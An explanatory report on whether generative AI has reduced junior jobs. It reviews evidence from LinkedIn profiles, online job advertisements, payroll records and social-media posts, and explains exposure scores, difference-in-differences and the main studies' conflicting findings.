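# AI and junior jobs: the evidence from LinkedIn and online job advertisements

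## What are these data, and how is an effect of AI measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound in response to a request in ordinary language. It reached the general public in November 2022, when the US company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It is good at drafting, summarising and writing routine code, tasks that many employers give to new recruits. Economists have therefore since tried to find out whether employers want fewer people at the start of their careers and, if so, whether AI is the reason.

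Much of the evidence comes from LinkedIn, the professional networking site where people publish their work histories, and from job advertisements that employers publish online. Both sources contain many millions of records and become available within days or weeks, but they include only what people and firms choose to publish. Researchers therefore compare them with payroll data, government records and surveys.

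### Who makes the records

The quickest record is a social network post, in which a worker announces a new job or a layoff, or a company announces that AI has taken over some of its work. Anyone can read a post as soon as it is published, but posts show only what workers and companies choose to announce.

A job ad records an employer's stated intention to recruit. The employer or a recruiter writes it, and data companies copy it from the web. Lightcast, one of the largest of these companies, uses programs to collect ads from job boards and company websites. Its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* reports over 220,000 current and past sources, and a 36-hour delay before ads from sites visited daily enter the data. Since the same job often appears on several sites, Lightcast counts ads with matching title, company and location as one job for 60 days. A job advertised every day for a year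 on different sites would therefore count six times. The job site Indeed publishes figures from its own ads. Indeed Hiring Lab's *job postings tracker* is a daily series, updated weekly, in which 100 is the level on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic, and 101 means one percent more ads than on that day.

Profile data come from workers, who enter their employer, job title and start and end dates on LinkedIn and similar sites. Revelio Labs, a US workforce-data firm that also collects ads, gathers these profiles, removes fakes and duplicates, and standardises the rest, so that "BofA" and "Bank of America" become one employer. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) gives a sample of about 104 million US profiles, or some 65 percent of the workforce. The firm publishes new estimates every month, a day before the government's jobs report. But people can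 take months to update a profile, especially after a layoff, and data collectors revisit each profile only occasionally. To correct for this lag, Revelio Labs estimates the moves not yet entered from how earlier months filled in, so the newest months in such a series are partly a forecast.

Employers, or companies that run payrolls for them, create payroll data when they pay people, so the data do not depend on anyone remembering to update a record. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records up to June 2026 from the US payroll company ADP. They preferred payroll data to ads and social-media records partly because AI may change what people and firms publish as well as what they do. However, a payroll company's data cover only its own clients.

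Government records come from the filings that employers must make for tax and social insurance. They cover all or nearly all formal jobs but come out more slowly. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which the US government builds from unemployment-insurance filings, is published several months after the quarter it covers. In household surveys, interviewers ask a sample of people whether they have a job, what it is and whether they are looking for one. The main US survey covers around 60,000 households a month, and its results are published early the next month. It includes unemployed people, who do not appear in payroll records. But few interviews remain once a researcher selects 22-to-25-year-olds in a single occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the standard US statistics either lack the necessary detail on young workers by occupation or include too few of them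 for precise estimates.

### Ads, hires, departures and the number employed

People often say that jobs are falling without specifying whether they mean openings, hires or employment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes stocks, which it counts at one moment, from flows, which it counts over a period. In its monthly survey of employers, job openings are a stock, counted on the last business day of the month. Hires and separations are flows, counted over the whole month. Separations include quits, layoffs and discharges, and other departures such as retirements. Monthly hires can be added up to give a year's total, but monthly openings can't, because one unfilled job could be counted in all twelve months. Employment, the number of people in work, is also a stock. The Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines it as everyone on the payroll who worked or received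 pay in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

Ads can be counted as new or active. An ad that stays online from January to March counts as a new ad only in January, but as an active ad in all three months. If employers take longer to fill vacancies, the number of active ads rises even if they want no more staff than before. An ad also does not necessarily correspond to one hire. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* acknowledges that an ad may represent one opening, several, or none if it is a ghost job, which the employer does not intend to fill soon or ever. Lightcast calls its data a measure of "recruitment marketing". The official survey counts only openings for which the employer is actively recruiting and which it intends to fill within 30 days.

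Researchers infer hires and departures from the job dates that people enter on their profiles. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, count a hire when someone joins a firm from a job elsewhere or starts the first job on their profile. They count a departure when a position ends and the person either moves to another firm or lists nothing afterwards. They count a move to a higher level within the same firm as a promotion.

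Employment at the end of a year equals employment at the start, plus hires, minus departures. Take a firm with 100 junior workers, a fifth of whom leave every year for other jobs or further study. If it hires 20 a year, it stays at 100. If it cuts hiring to 12 a year and changes nothing else, it has 92 junior workers after one year and about 86 after two. The number keeps falling towards 60, where 12 hires match 12 departures. The firm has laid nobody off, and its annual departures fall from 20 towards 12 because there are fewer people left to leave. Neither layoff announcements nor a count of departures alone would show that its junior workforce had shrunk.

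The junior share of hires, meaning junior hires divided by all hires in the same period, is also easy to misread because it can fall even when junior hiring doesn't. A firm that hires 40 juniors and 60 seniors has a share of 40 percent. If it hires 40 juniors and 100 seniors the next year, the share drops to about 29 percent.

### Three meanings of "junior"

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records, which let them define their youngest group by age, 22 to 25. Age is easy to check and does not depend on how a firm words its job titles. But the group can include a 24-year-old team leader, and it leaves out a 40-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer. People also leave the group when they turn 26. If a firm's workers in this group are spread evenly over the four ages, about a quarter of them turn 26 each year, and the firm has to replace them to keep its number of young workers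 steady.

Job ads don't state the age of the person hired, so researchers identify junior jobs by the experience that employers ask for. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) classes an ad for a software developer as junior if it requires three years' experience or less, and as senior if it requires four or more. Its main analysis leaves out ads that state no requirement. Under this definition, the number of junior ads can fall because employers stop advertising some jobs, or because they advertise the same jobs but raise the requirement, for example from two years to four. Both changes make it harder for beginners to enter the occupation, but the second need not change the number of jobs.

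The third definition comes from an algorithm by Revelio Labs, which gives each position on a profile one score based on the current job's title, company and industry, another based on the person's work history, and a third based on the person's age. It averages the scores and sorts the result into seven levels, from Entry (such as a paralegal or a trainee software engineer) to Senior Executive. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the two lowest levels, Entry and Junior, as junior and the other five as senior. Revelio's examples of the Junior level include a bookkeeper who handles incoming payments, a job that many people hold well into middle age.

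These definitions can cover groups of very different sizes. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, Entry and Junior positions make up about 55 percent of the average firm's workforce, while workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Two papers on "junior workers" may therefore cover largely different people, so a percentage from one does not apply to the other.

### Exposure and adoption

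To look for an effect of AI, researchers need to know which jobs it might affect. Most of them use an AI exposure score, and the best known comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. The answers fall into three classes:

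- E1: the model alone could do this, through an ordinary chat window.
- E2: the model alone could not, but software that someone might build on top of it could.
- E0: neither could.

An occupation's score is a weighted share of its tasks, in which a task that O\*NET marks as core counts twice as much as a supplemental one. Alpha, the strictest version, counts only E1 tasks. Beta, which later papers mostly use, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half weight, because the extra software that E2 tasks require takes time and money to build. Zeta counts both in full.

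Suppose a clerk has two core tasks, drafting letters (E1) and searching the firm's files (E2), and two supplemental tasks, proofreading (E1) and greeting visitors (E0). Each core task has a weight of 1/3 and each supplemental task a weight of 1/6. Alpha counts only the E1 tasks, so it is 1/3 + 1/6, or 0.50. Beta adds half the weight of the E2 task, for a total of about 0.67, and zeta adds all of it, for about 0.83. Researchers usually rank occupations by such a score and compare the top group, often the top fifth or quarter, with the bottom group.

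The score is a judgement, based on ratings by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The human raters were the authors and contractors who had experience of reviewing model output, and few of them would have known the occupations first-hand. On the split that beta uses, human raters and GPT-4 agreed in about 66 percent of cases, though their averages for whole occupations were closer. The ratings were made with the models of early 2023 in mind, and the score does not change as models improve. Most importantly, Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tasks in which AI would replace a worker from tasks in which it would make the worker more useful, so a high score is compatible with either.

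Exposure also does not mean that anyone uses AI. An accountant at a firm that forbids chatbots has the same score as an accountant at a firm that relies on them. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review these measures in *AI and jobs* and object that the measures assess technical feasibility but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt AI. Scoring occupations by actual use partly addresses this problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do this with data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The data cover how many conversations with Claude concern each occupation's tasks and whether users hand the task over or work on it together with the model. These scores still describe an occupation as a whole rather than any particular employer.

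Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms or workers are counted. In 2026, about 20 percent of firms in a US Census Bureau survey reported using AI, while more than 40 percent of employed people in a household survey used it at work. More than half the clients of Ramp, an expense-management company, were paying for AI tools. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), attributes most of the variation to differences in method. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the share of firms using it is lower than the share weighted by employment, and Ramp's clients are disproportionately technology firms.

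A survey percentage doesn't identify which firms use AI, so economists studying individual firms look for evidence of adoption in other records. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least once for someone to bring generative AI into its work. This misses firms whose employees use chatbots without any such project. Those firms are in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured difference between adopters and other firms smaller than the real one.

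### Difference-in-differences

Most of the research compares the change in one group with the change in another, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose jobs in exposed occupations go from 100 to 90 between late 2022 and 2026, while all other jobs go from 100 to 105. The first group changed by −10 and the second by +5, so the estimate is

(90 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −15.

The other jobs are used to estimate what would have happened to exposed jobs without AI, which nobody can observe. If exposed jobs would also have reached 105, then AI accounts for the whole difference between 105 and 90. This estimate relies on what economists call the parallel-trends assumption, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Westby and colleagues make the equivalent assumption for junior and senior software ads, that the gap between them would have continued smoothly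 through November 2022 without ChatGPT.

The assumption fails if there is a confounder, which is another cause that affects the same jobs at around the same time. One candidate is interest rates, which the US central bank began to raise sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR also names over-hiring during the pandemic and the spread of remote work. If higher interest rates alone would have left exposed jobs at 97 and other jobs at 105, they account for 8 of the 15 points, and AI explains only the fall from 97 to 90. The estimate would still be 15 points, and we couldn't work out AI's share from the four original numbers.

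Data from before the event can help test this assumption. If exposed jobs stood at 105 a year before the event and other jobs at 95, exposed jobs were already falling by 10 points a year relative to the others, and much of the later gap might have opened anyway. This earlier difference in trends is called a pre-trend. Researchers look for one by plotting the gap month by month before and after the event and checking that it was flat beforehand. A flat line makes the assumption more believable, but a confounder could still have arrived at the same time as AI.

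Another safeguard is a third comparison, between junior and senior workers. Suppose the gap of 15 is for juniors, and the gap for seniors in the same two groups of occupations is only 5. A shock that hit everyone in exposed occupations equally should appear in both figures, so subtracting 5 from 15 leaves 10 points that are specific to juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger apply this method to firms, comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and then adopters with non-adopters. The subtraction removes the effect of a shock that hits a firm's whole staff equally, but not of one that falls mainly on juniors. If AI also reduced senior jobs, the subtraction removes part of the real effect as well.

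Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt. A company that already planned to run with a smaller, more experienced staff may also be more likely to invest in AI, and the plan would then explain both the adoption and the missing junior jobs. The decline in junior hiring can also start before any adoption that a researcher can date, because a firm may stop recruiting juniors when it expects AI to do their work the following year.

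The estimate is also accurate only if AI does not affect the comparison group. Suppose both groups would have reached 103 without AI, but graduates who could not find exposed jobs took jobs in the comparison group and raised it to 105. AI has then lowered the exposed group by 13 points, to 90, but the estimate is 15 because it includes the 2-point rise in the comparison group.

A gap of 15 between the two groups would not mean that employment fell by 15 percent, or that it fell at all, even if AI caused the whole gap. The researcher sets both groups to 100 at the start, whatever their real size. If exposed occupations hold a fifth of all jobs, total employment in the example rises from 100 to 102.

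## Can people's posts on LinkedIn and other social networks measure job loss to AI?

Posts can track how many people are losing their jobs, at least for a while and if they are checked against official figures, but nobody has shown that they can measure how many of those jobs were lost to AI. No study appears to have used LinkedIn posts to estimate AI's effect on employment. Most "LinkedIn evidence" comes from profiles and job ads instead, and the best research on posts uses Twitter (now X).

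### How posts become a statistic

Researchers start by collecting a large sample of public posts, or all the posts of a large group of users whose profiles place them in one country. They then find the few posts in which someone discloses a job loss or a search for work. Next they adjust for differences between the network's users and the population. Finally they compare the resulting series with an official one, usually the number of Americans who file new claims for unemployment insurance each week.

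The adjustment reweights groups of users to match their shares of the population. Suppose people under 30 make up half of a network's users but a quarter of all adults. Suppose also that 4 percent of the younger users and 1 percent of the older ones say they have lost a job. The raw average is 2.5 percent. Giving the younger group a weight of one quarter and the older group three quarters lowers the figure to 1.75 percent.

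### The Michigan index and its decline

In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows* (2014), Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues at the University of Michigan built one of the first indexes of job loss from social media posts. They searched 19.3 billion tweets, about a tenth of all those posted from July 2011 to early November 2013, for phrases such as "lost my job" and "laid off". About one tweet in 8,000 matched. They dropped "fired" because people often wrote "fired up", and "lost my work" because it usually meant a computer problem.

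This left ten weekly series, which the team combined into one index by extracting the movement they had most in common. They compared this index with about 50 economists' forecasts of each week's claims, made before the government published the figures. The index explained about 15 percent of the variation in the economists' errors for the first official figure, and 19 percent for the revised figure published a week later. So the posts contained some information that the economists didn't have. The posts were also unaffected by an error in the official data, which showed a drop in claims in September 2013 because of a processing problem in California.

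The same paper documents two ways in which such counts go wrong. Tweets containing the word "unemployment" were about a third more common in weeks when the government published its monthly jobs report, so people were partly discussing the statistics that the index was supposed to predict. The team subtracted this effect. Tweets about a "pink slip", an American term for a dismissal notice, also jumped in December 2012. The team suspected that the cause was an advertising campaign for UGG footwear called "Pink Slip".

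The paper came out in March 2014. The index and actual claims began to diverge in the middle of that year and did not come back into agreement, according to Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, examines a similar failure in detail. The tone of tweets containing the word "jobs" moved closely with a survey of consumer confidence from 2008 until 2011, but then the relationship disappeared. Only about 28 percent of these tweets concerned the writer's own work. Another 27 percent were advertisements, and 12 percent had nothing to do with employment, such as those about Steve Jobs. Removing the irrelevant tweets and using better software to judge tone did not restore the relationship. Two series can easily look related if both drift in one direction for a few years, and Conrad and colleagues concluded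 that they had no evidence this relationship had ever been more than chance.

### Language models that recognise job loss

Later researchers replaced fixed phrases with language models trained to recognise disclosures of employment status however they are worded. Such disclosures are so rare that a random sample of posts contains few examples to learn from. *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter* (Tonneau, Adjodah and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with active learning, in which the model helps choose which posts people label next. A few rounds greatly improved the detection of five types of disclosure in three languages.

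Some of the same researchers then applied the method to unemployment claims. For *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) collected tweets by 31.5 million US users from January 2020 to December 2022. They trained a model, JoblessBERT, on 8,838 labelled tweets to detect when users disclosed that they were unemployed, and compared it with a list of 75 phrases. About 93 percent of the tweets matched by the phrase list were real disclosures, but the list found only 29 percent of the disclosures in a test set. At the same accuracy, JoblessBERT found 77 percent, including misspelt ones such as "neeeeeed a job".

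Lee and colleagues' index is the share of active users who disclosed that they were unemployed during the past seven days. They used software to infer users' age and gender, largely from profile pictures, and reweighted the index to match census figures. They then added it to a forecast that already used past claims and the economists' predictions. Over the two weeks before each official release, the index reduced the typical forecast error by 54.3 percent on average, so an error of 100,000 claims would shrink to about 46,000. Without reweighting, the JoblessBERT index reduced the error by 38.6 percent. The phrase list reduced it by 28.5 percent.

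JoblessBERT's clearest success came in the week of 14 to 21 March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the US economy. Two days before the week ended, the forecast without Twitter data was about 327,000 claims, and the forecast with JoblessBERT was 2.66 million. The actual number was 2.9 million. The error measure behind the 54.3 percent figure gives large misses extra weight, so the spring of 2020 strongly affects that figure. But the model also beat the standard forecast in 2021 and 2022.

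Other studies found similar results. In *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time* (2023), US Federal Reserve economists Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues found that their own Twitter indicator tracked job loss well during the pandemic, when unemployment claims were an imperfect guide. In *280 Characters to Employment* (2024), Sobol, Tonneau and colleagues used tweets to build an index of vacancies that correlated strongly with official statistics from 2015 to 2022.

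None of this measures the effect of AI. The data that Lee and colleagues used end a month after ChatGPT appeared, and their model is designed to detect unemployment, whatever its cause. Repeating the study on current posts would be difficult because X has restricted researchers' access to its data since 2023.

### The nearest study of AI

LinkedIn reports in the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) that posts about AI on its platform rose 66 percent in a year. That figure measures attention to AI rather than job loss, because it would include posts recommending a chatbot as well as posts blaming AI for a layoff.

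Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, come closest to testing whether online discussion predicts changes in employment. They counted Reddit posts and news articles about uses of language models in 13 groups of occupations. For each occupation, they tested whether past discussion improved forecasts of job ads, net hiring, time in a job or time out of work over forecasts based only on that outcome's history. This is a Granger causality test, which does not establish cause. Discussion predicted changes one to seven months ahead, most consistently in occupations such as computing, education and the arts. The study used about 4 million LinkedIn profiles and some job ads from the site, but no LinkedIn posts.

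There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The main analysis covers only about two years of monthly data, June 2022 to June 2024, a shorter period than the one in which the tone of "jobs" tweets seemed to track consumer confidence. It tests 728 combinations of thirteen occupations, two sources, four outcomes and seven possible delays, and about seven of them would pass a 1 percent significance threshold by chance alone. The delays are also odd if AI is the explanation. Ads for healthcare jobs changed within a month of the discussion, while ads for computing jobs, where people were adopting AI fastest, took five months. The study does not separate junior workers from others, so even a reliable prediction would not show whether junior workers were the ones affected.

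### When posts double and job loss doesn't

The number of people who post about losing a job depends on how many lose one and what share of them post about it. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs in March and 2 percent of them post about it, for a total of 2,000 posts. Another 100,000 lose their jobs in September, but announcing a layoff has become more common by then, so 4 percent post, for a total of 4,000. A researcher who applied March's ratio of 50 lost jobs per post would estimate 200,000 losses in September, twice the true number.

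Now suppose that 5 percent of the March posts and 20 percent of the September posts blame AI. The number of posts blaming AI has risen from 100 to 800, but the number of job losses AI caused may have stayed the same, whether at 1,000 a month or at zero.

Reweighting by age does not solve this problem if people of every age have become more willing to post. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe how willing different groups are to disclose unemployment, because they see only those who do. For total job loss, the researcher could compare the index with official unemployment claims, which would be flat from March to September, see that the index was wrong, and recalibrate it. But claims do not record whether AI was responsible, so the researcher can't use them to check the 800 posts.

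Posts about layoffs also miss the junior jobs that disappear because a firm hires fewer people. The people it would have hired don't know that they would have got a job there, though some of them may post that they are looking for work. Antenucci and colleagues built a separate index from phrases about job search, but did not test it statistically against official data because they had no close equivalent.

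### Who posts, and whose posts people see

Even JoblessBERT overcounted unemployed people under 20. Its results matched official data better for users in their twenties and thirties, who include most people at the start of their careers, than for users over 40. Some kinds of job loss also prompt fewer posts. Official unemployment claims rise around the new year and in summer, when seasonal jobs end, but Antenucci and colleagues found no matching rise in tweets. They suggested that people don't announce the end of a job they always knew was temporary. If so, people would also be less likely to post when a firm doesn't renew their internship or fixed-term contract, which is one way junior workers could lose out to AI.

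Social media feeds can also give a misleading picture of the job market because networks tend to show users the posts that attract the most engagement. In *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, Bose (2026) compared optimistic posts about AI and work, from accounts such as those of technology executives, with posts about AI's harm to workers. In the combined sample of 763 posts, the optimistic posts received about four times as much engagement on average, counting likes, reposts and quotes.

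That number needs a lot of caution. Bose found no significant difference when selecting posts by keyword alone, or in 647 Reddit posts. The optimistic accounts also had about nine times as many followers as the worker-side accounts. Bose corrected for this by dividing engagement by the logarithm of the follower count, which shrinks the ninefold gap to about 16 percent. Dividing by the follower count itself would put the worker side ahead by about three to one. In the smaller sample of 96 posts that Bose used for this correction, the worker-side posts have an average following of exactly 725,000, the same as one technology journalist on the list, so they probably all come from that account. The study is therefore weak evidence about whose views X promotes, and it provides no information about the number of jobs lost.

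Posts are better evidence of what people believe than of job loss. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) sorted discussions of AI in Reddit's education communities by topic, and found that 15.7 percent were about worries over careers and the future. Most of these worries were personal, such as about which degrees are safe from AI. Only 0.9 percent of the discussions were about fears that AI would replace whole professions. Payroll records can't show that students are worried about their choice of degree, and these worries could affect which jobs they later apply for. But students can be wrong about the job market, and many have not yet tried to enter it.

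### Why a company might blame AI

When a company announces that AI has replaced some of its staff, the layoffs are usually real and can be counted, but it is doubtful whether AI caused them. Nolan (2025), in *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads*, reported that over 10,000 US job cuts that year had been linked to AI by early August. For comparison, about 250,000 Americans filed new unemployment claims in a single week just before the pandemic closures of March 2020. If the companies' announcements were complete and accurate, AI accounted for a tiny share of job loss, but there are reasons to doubt both.

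Companies can overstate the role of AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for layoffs or hiring freezes that really result from cost-cutting, over-hiring during the pandemic or poor performance. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) lists similar alternative explanations for recent layoffs. Saying that AI has made a company more efficient may impress investors more than admitting that it hired too many people. Bose cites press reports that share prices often rise after such announcements, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

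Companies can also understate AI's role in job cuts. A company that fears a public backlash may describe cuts made because of AI as a restructuring. If it stops recruiting juniors instead, it doesn't have to announce anything. Counts of announced AI layoffs could therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to tell which without evidence from inside the companies.

A job "lost to AI" can also mean several things. A company may dismiss staff because AI already does their work, because it expects AI to do so next year, or because it needs the money to buy AI equipment. An executive could honestly blame AI in all three cases, but AI has taken over the work only in the first. Laid-off workers who post about it often know only what their employer has told them, and many of their posts may therefore repeat one company's explanation.

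### Posts written by AI

A layoff post written with a chatbot can still describe a real job loss, but AI writing tools can distort a count of such posts. If drafting a post takes seconds, a larger share of people who lose their jobs may post about it, as in the example above. People can also use AI to invent layoff stories in large numbers to attract followers.

AI can also change the wording that classifiers rely on. JoblessBERT had an advantage over the phrase list partly because it recognised slang and spelling mistakes, which a chatbot would normally remove. A model trained on tweets from before ChatGPT might therefore miss real disclosures in polished prose, or mistake generated stories for real ones, until researchers label newer posts and retrain it. The share of LinkedIn posts written by AI is uncertain. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*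 (2025) estimates that AI had modified about 3 to 4 percent of LinkedIn job ads, but employers write those, and the figure for personal posts could be very different.

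## Have employers cut advertisements for junior jobs in AI-exposed work?

US employers have cut ads for both junior and experienced workers since 2022. Researchers disagree about whether junior jobs exposed to AI did worse than the rest. The best evidence that they did comes from software development in the first year after ChatGPT appeared. For the economy as a whole, two large analyses of job ads collected by Lightcast have conflicting results.

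### Counts without a comparison group

The most widely quoted number comes from Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025), which counts new ads for entry-level jobs that usually require at least some college education. By mid-2025, US employers were posting over 35 percent fewer of these ads than in January 2023, or more than 100,000 fewer a month. The comparison is only over time, so the drop includes the effect of everything else that changed, such as higher interest rates. The count also starts two months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether junior ads were already falling before the release.

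Revelio Labs also divided the ads by AI exposure, which it defines as the share of a job's activities that AI can perform. The changes since January 2023 were:

| | High exposure | Low exposure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level ads | down over 40% | down 33% | about 7 points |
| Other ads | down 27% | down 16% | 11 points |

Entry-level ads fell by a third even in jobs with low exposure to AI, so most of the decline probably has another cause. The gap between high- and low-exposure jobs is also wider for experienced workers than for beginners, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were mainly replacing juniors.

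Revelio Labs reached a different conclusion with a regression, which estimated how AI exposure and job ads were related while holding industry, month and the overall trend fixed. Exposure 10 percentage points higher went with 11 percent fewer entry-level ads and 7 percent more ads for other levels. In its example, demand for entry-level financial controllers, who have about 40 percent exposure, is 11 percent lower than demand for entry-level project administrators, who have about 30 percent. But this is a difference between occupations, not a change over time, and few companies would have hired a beginner as a financial controller before ChatGPT either.

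Counts from other companies vary widely. LinkUp's *Measuring the AI Hiring Shift* reports a 70 percent fall in entry-level ads, twice Revelio's figure, although the total number of active US ads has stayed between 7 and 8 million since early 2022. Different starting dates, different definitions of entry-level and the choice between counting new or active ads could all contribute to the gap.

Newer figures from New York City also start close to the peak of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, so part of the fall they show is probably a return to normal. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, reported in September that entry-level ads for computing and mathematical jobs in the city had fallen 49 percent since 2022, citing a report by the Center for an Urban Future, a non-profit. The Center had earlier counted 37 percent fewer entry-level jobs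 of all kinds in 2024 than in 2022, a loss of nearly 30,000, according to Bloomberg's *For young New York job hunters, entry-level roles are vanishing*. Despite the headline, Wilkins thinks it very unlikely that entry-level jobs would recover if every chatbot were shut down.

A count of ads for a single month can't show a decline. Suppose that 13 percent of the AI-related jobs that large US companies advertise on LinkedIn one January are entry-level. That share has fallen if it was 20 percent a year earlier, but risen if it was 8 percent. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published in Liberty Street Economics by three researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that less than 10 percent of US ads in January 2026 were for occupations that scored 0.4 or more on a scale of AI exposure from 0 to 1. That figure could follow either a steep fall or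 steady growth, so the researchers had to track ads over several years and compare exposed occupations with others.

### Software developers

Westby and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for a single occupation. They used Lightcast ads for US software developers from 12 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 12 months after. They counted the ads for each job title in each metropolitan area every month, and compared junior ads (up to three years' experience) with senior ones. Junior ads fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ads. The gap showed no clear trend before the release, and the relative decline in junior ads afterward lasted for the rest of the period.

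The 14 percent is only the extra fall for juniors. Ads at both levels fell far more than that. The main sample has 45,473 ads for October 2022 and 18,923 for October 2023, a fall of 58 percent. This somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the sample leaves out combinations of title and place with fewer than five ads in a month, and these became more common as ads became scarce. Even so, young developers looking for work in 2023 suffered mainly from a slump that also affected experienced developers.

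To check whether junior ads were falling relative to senior ads in all technical work, Westby and colleagues repeated the comparison for mechanical engineers, whose work is more physical and less exposed to AI, and found no clear break in November 2022. They also compared software developers with people in other computing and mathematical occupations. Junior ads in those other occupations fell by about 14 percent relative to senior ads, and the relative fall was 11 to 13 percent larger for developers. Together, these figures imply a fall of about 25 percent for developers, well above the first estimate of 14 to 15 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than that narrow range suggests.

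The pattern across employers fits an AI explanation only partly. Large firms adopt AI more often, and junior ads fell by about 20 percent relative to senior ads at the largest firms, compared with 13 percent at the others. Among industries, the fall was about 20 percent where employers advertise many software jobs and 4 percent where they advertise a moderate number. But it was 23 percent in industries that advertise very few, including hotels, restaurants and public administration. That last figure is based on few observations, so it may be due to chance.

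The timing also makes it harder to attribute the shift to AI. The balance changed almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, so employers would have had to change their recruitment within weeks of trying a new chatbot. Technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring at the time. A company that needs to save money may well stop recruiting trainees before it stops replacing experienced engineers, and this would look the same in the data. The comparison with mechanical engineering doesn't rule this out, because that field didn't have the same hiring boom. Westby and colleagues accept that AI was not the only influence on demand for developers. Their estimate also ends in late 2023, before far more capable coding tools came out.

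### All exposed occupations

The World Bank paper *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025) finds the largest effect across the economy. It analyses 285 million Lightcast ads from the start of 2018 to mid-2025, comparing occupations above and below the median for how easily AI could substitute for the worker. It also accounts for each occupation's overall exposure to AI, because AI may help workers in exposed jobs rather than replace them. After ChatGPT's release, ads for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the others. The gap was 6 percent in the first year and 18 percent by the third.

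The fall was larger for jobs with low entry requirements, at 18 percent for ads that did not require an advanced degree and 20 percent for ads that did not require extensive experience. Both groups include some jobs that aren't for beginners, since most experienced workers don't need an advanced degree either. By field, the largest falls were 40 percent in administrative support and 30 percent in professional services.

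Liberty Street Economics also used Lightcast data but found little sign of an AI effect. Its exposure scores come from Anthropic and give most weight to tasks that people already hand over to AI. Ads for occupations scoring 0.2 or more declined relative to ads for other occupations, but the decline began before 2022, did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT appeared, and levelled off after 2023. If AI were gradually taking over these jobs, the gap should have kept growing, as it did in the study by Liu and colleagues.

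The researchers then compared junior and senior ads within the exposed occupations. The difference between them fluctuated from 2018 to 2025 without a clear trend. Economists at Google also found that junior and senior ads fell together.

These results may be compatible. Software development is only one of many exposed occupations, so a fall in its junior ads might not show up in an average across all of them. The studies also define "junior" differently. Westby and colleagues used the years of experience requested in the ad, while Liberty Street Economics used Lightcast's label, which also draws on other information in the ad. If an employer keeps an ad for a junior developer but asks for four years of experience instead of three, the number of junior ads falls by one under the first method but may not under the second.

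The disagreement with the World Bank paper is harder to resolve. The exposure scores may explain it, since the jobs that AI could most easily take over are not always the ones in which people already use it to take over work. Another possible explanation is that ads for the replaceable occupations were already falling relative to other ads before ChatGPT. Using both scores in the same analysis would show which explanation is right. People can also do many exposed jobs from home, so either gap may partly reflect changes in remote work.

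Two other analyses found no effect on the total number of ads. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, combined Lightcast ads with a Census Bureau survey of AI use and found no reduction in ads at firms or in industries that had adopted AI more. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in ads or layoffs in more exposed occupations as generative AI spread. Both results are evidence against AI having caused the general slowdown in hiring, but they are weaker evidence about junior jobs, because a firm that drops ten junior ads and adds ten for senior engineers has the same total as before.

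Gains in some exposed jobs may also hide losses in others. Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, found that generative AI reduced demand in jobs made up of structured mental tasks and increased it in jobs where people work with AI. An analysis that puts both kinds of job in one "exposed" group could find no overall change. This may be why Liu and colleagues, who tried to distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI assisting them, found a fall when others did not.

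### The junior share of ads

In Westby and colleagues' main sample, the junior share of software ads fell only slightly, from 20.9 percent in October 2021 to 20.2 percent in October 2022, then dropped to 14.5 percent by October 2023. Over that second year, the share of ads that stated no experience requirement rose from 30.2 to 34.6 percent, which offset about three-quarters of the junior decline. The senior share rose by only 1.3 points, to 50.9 percent.

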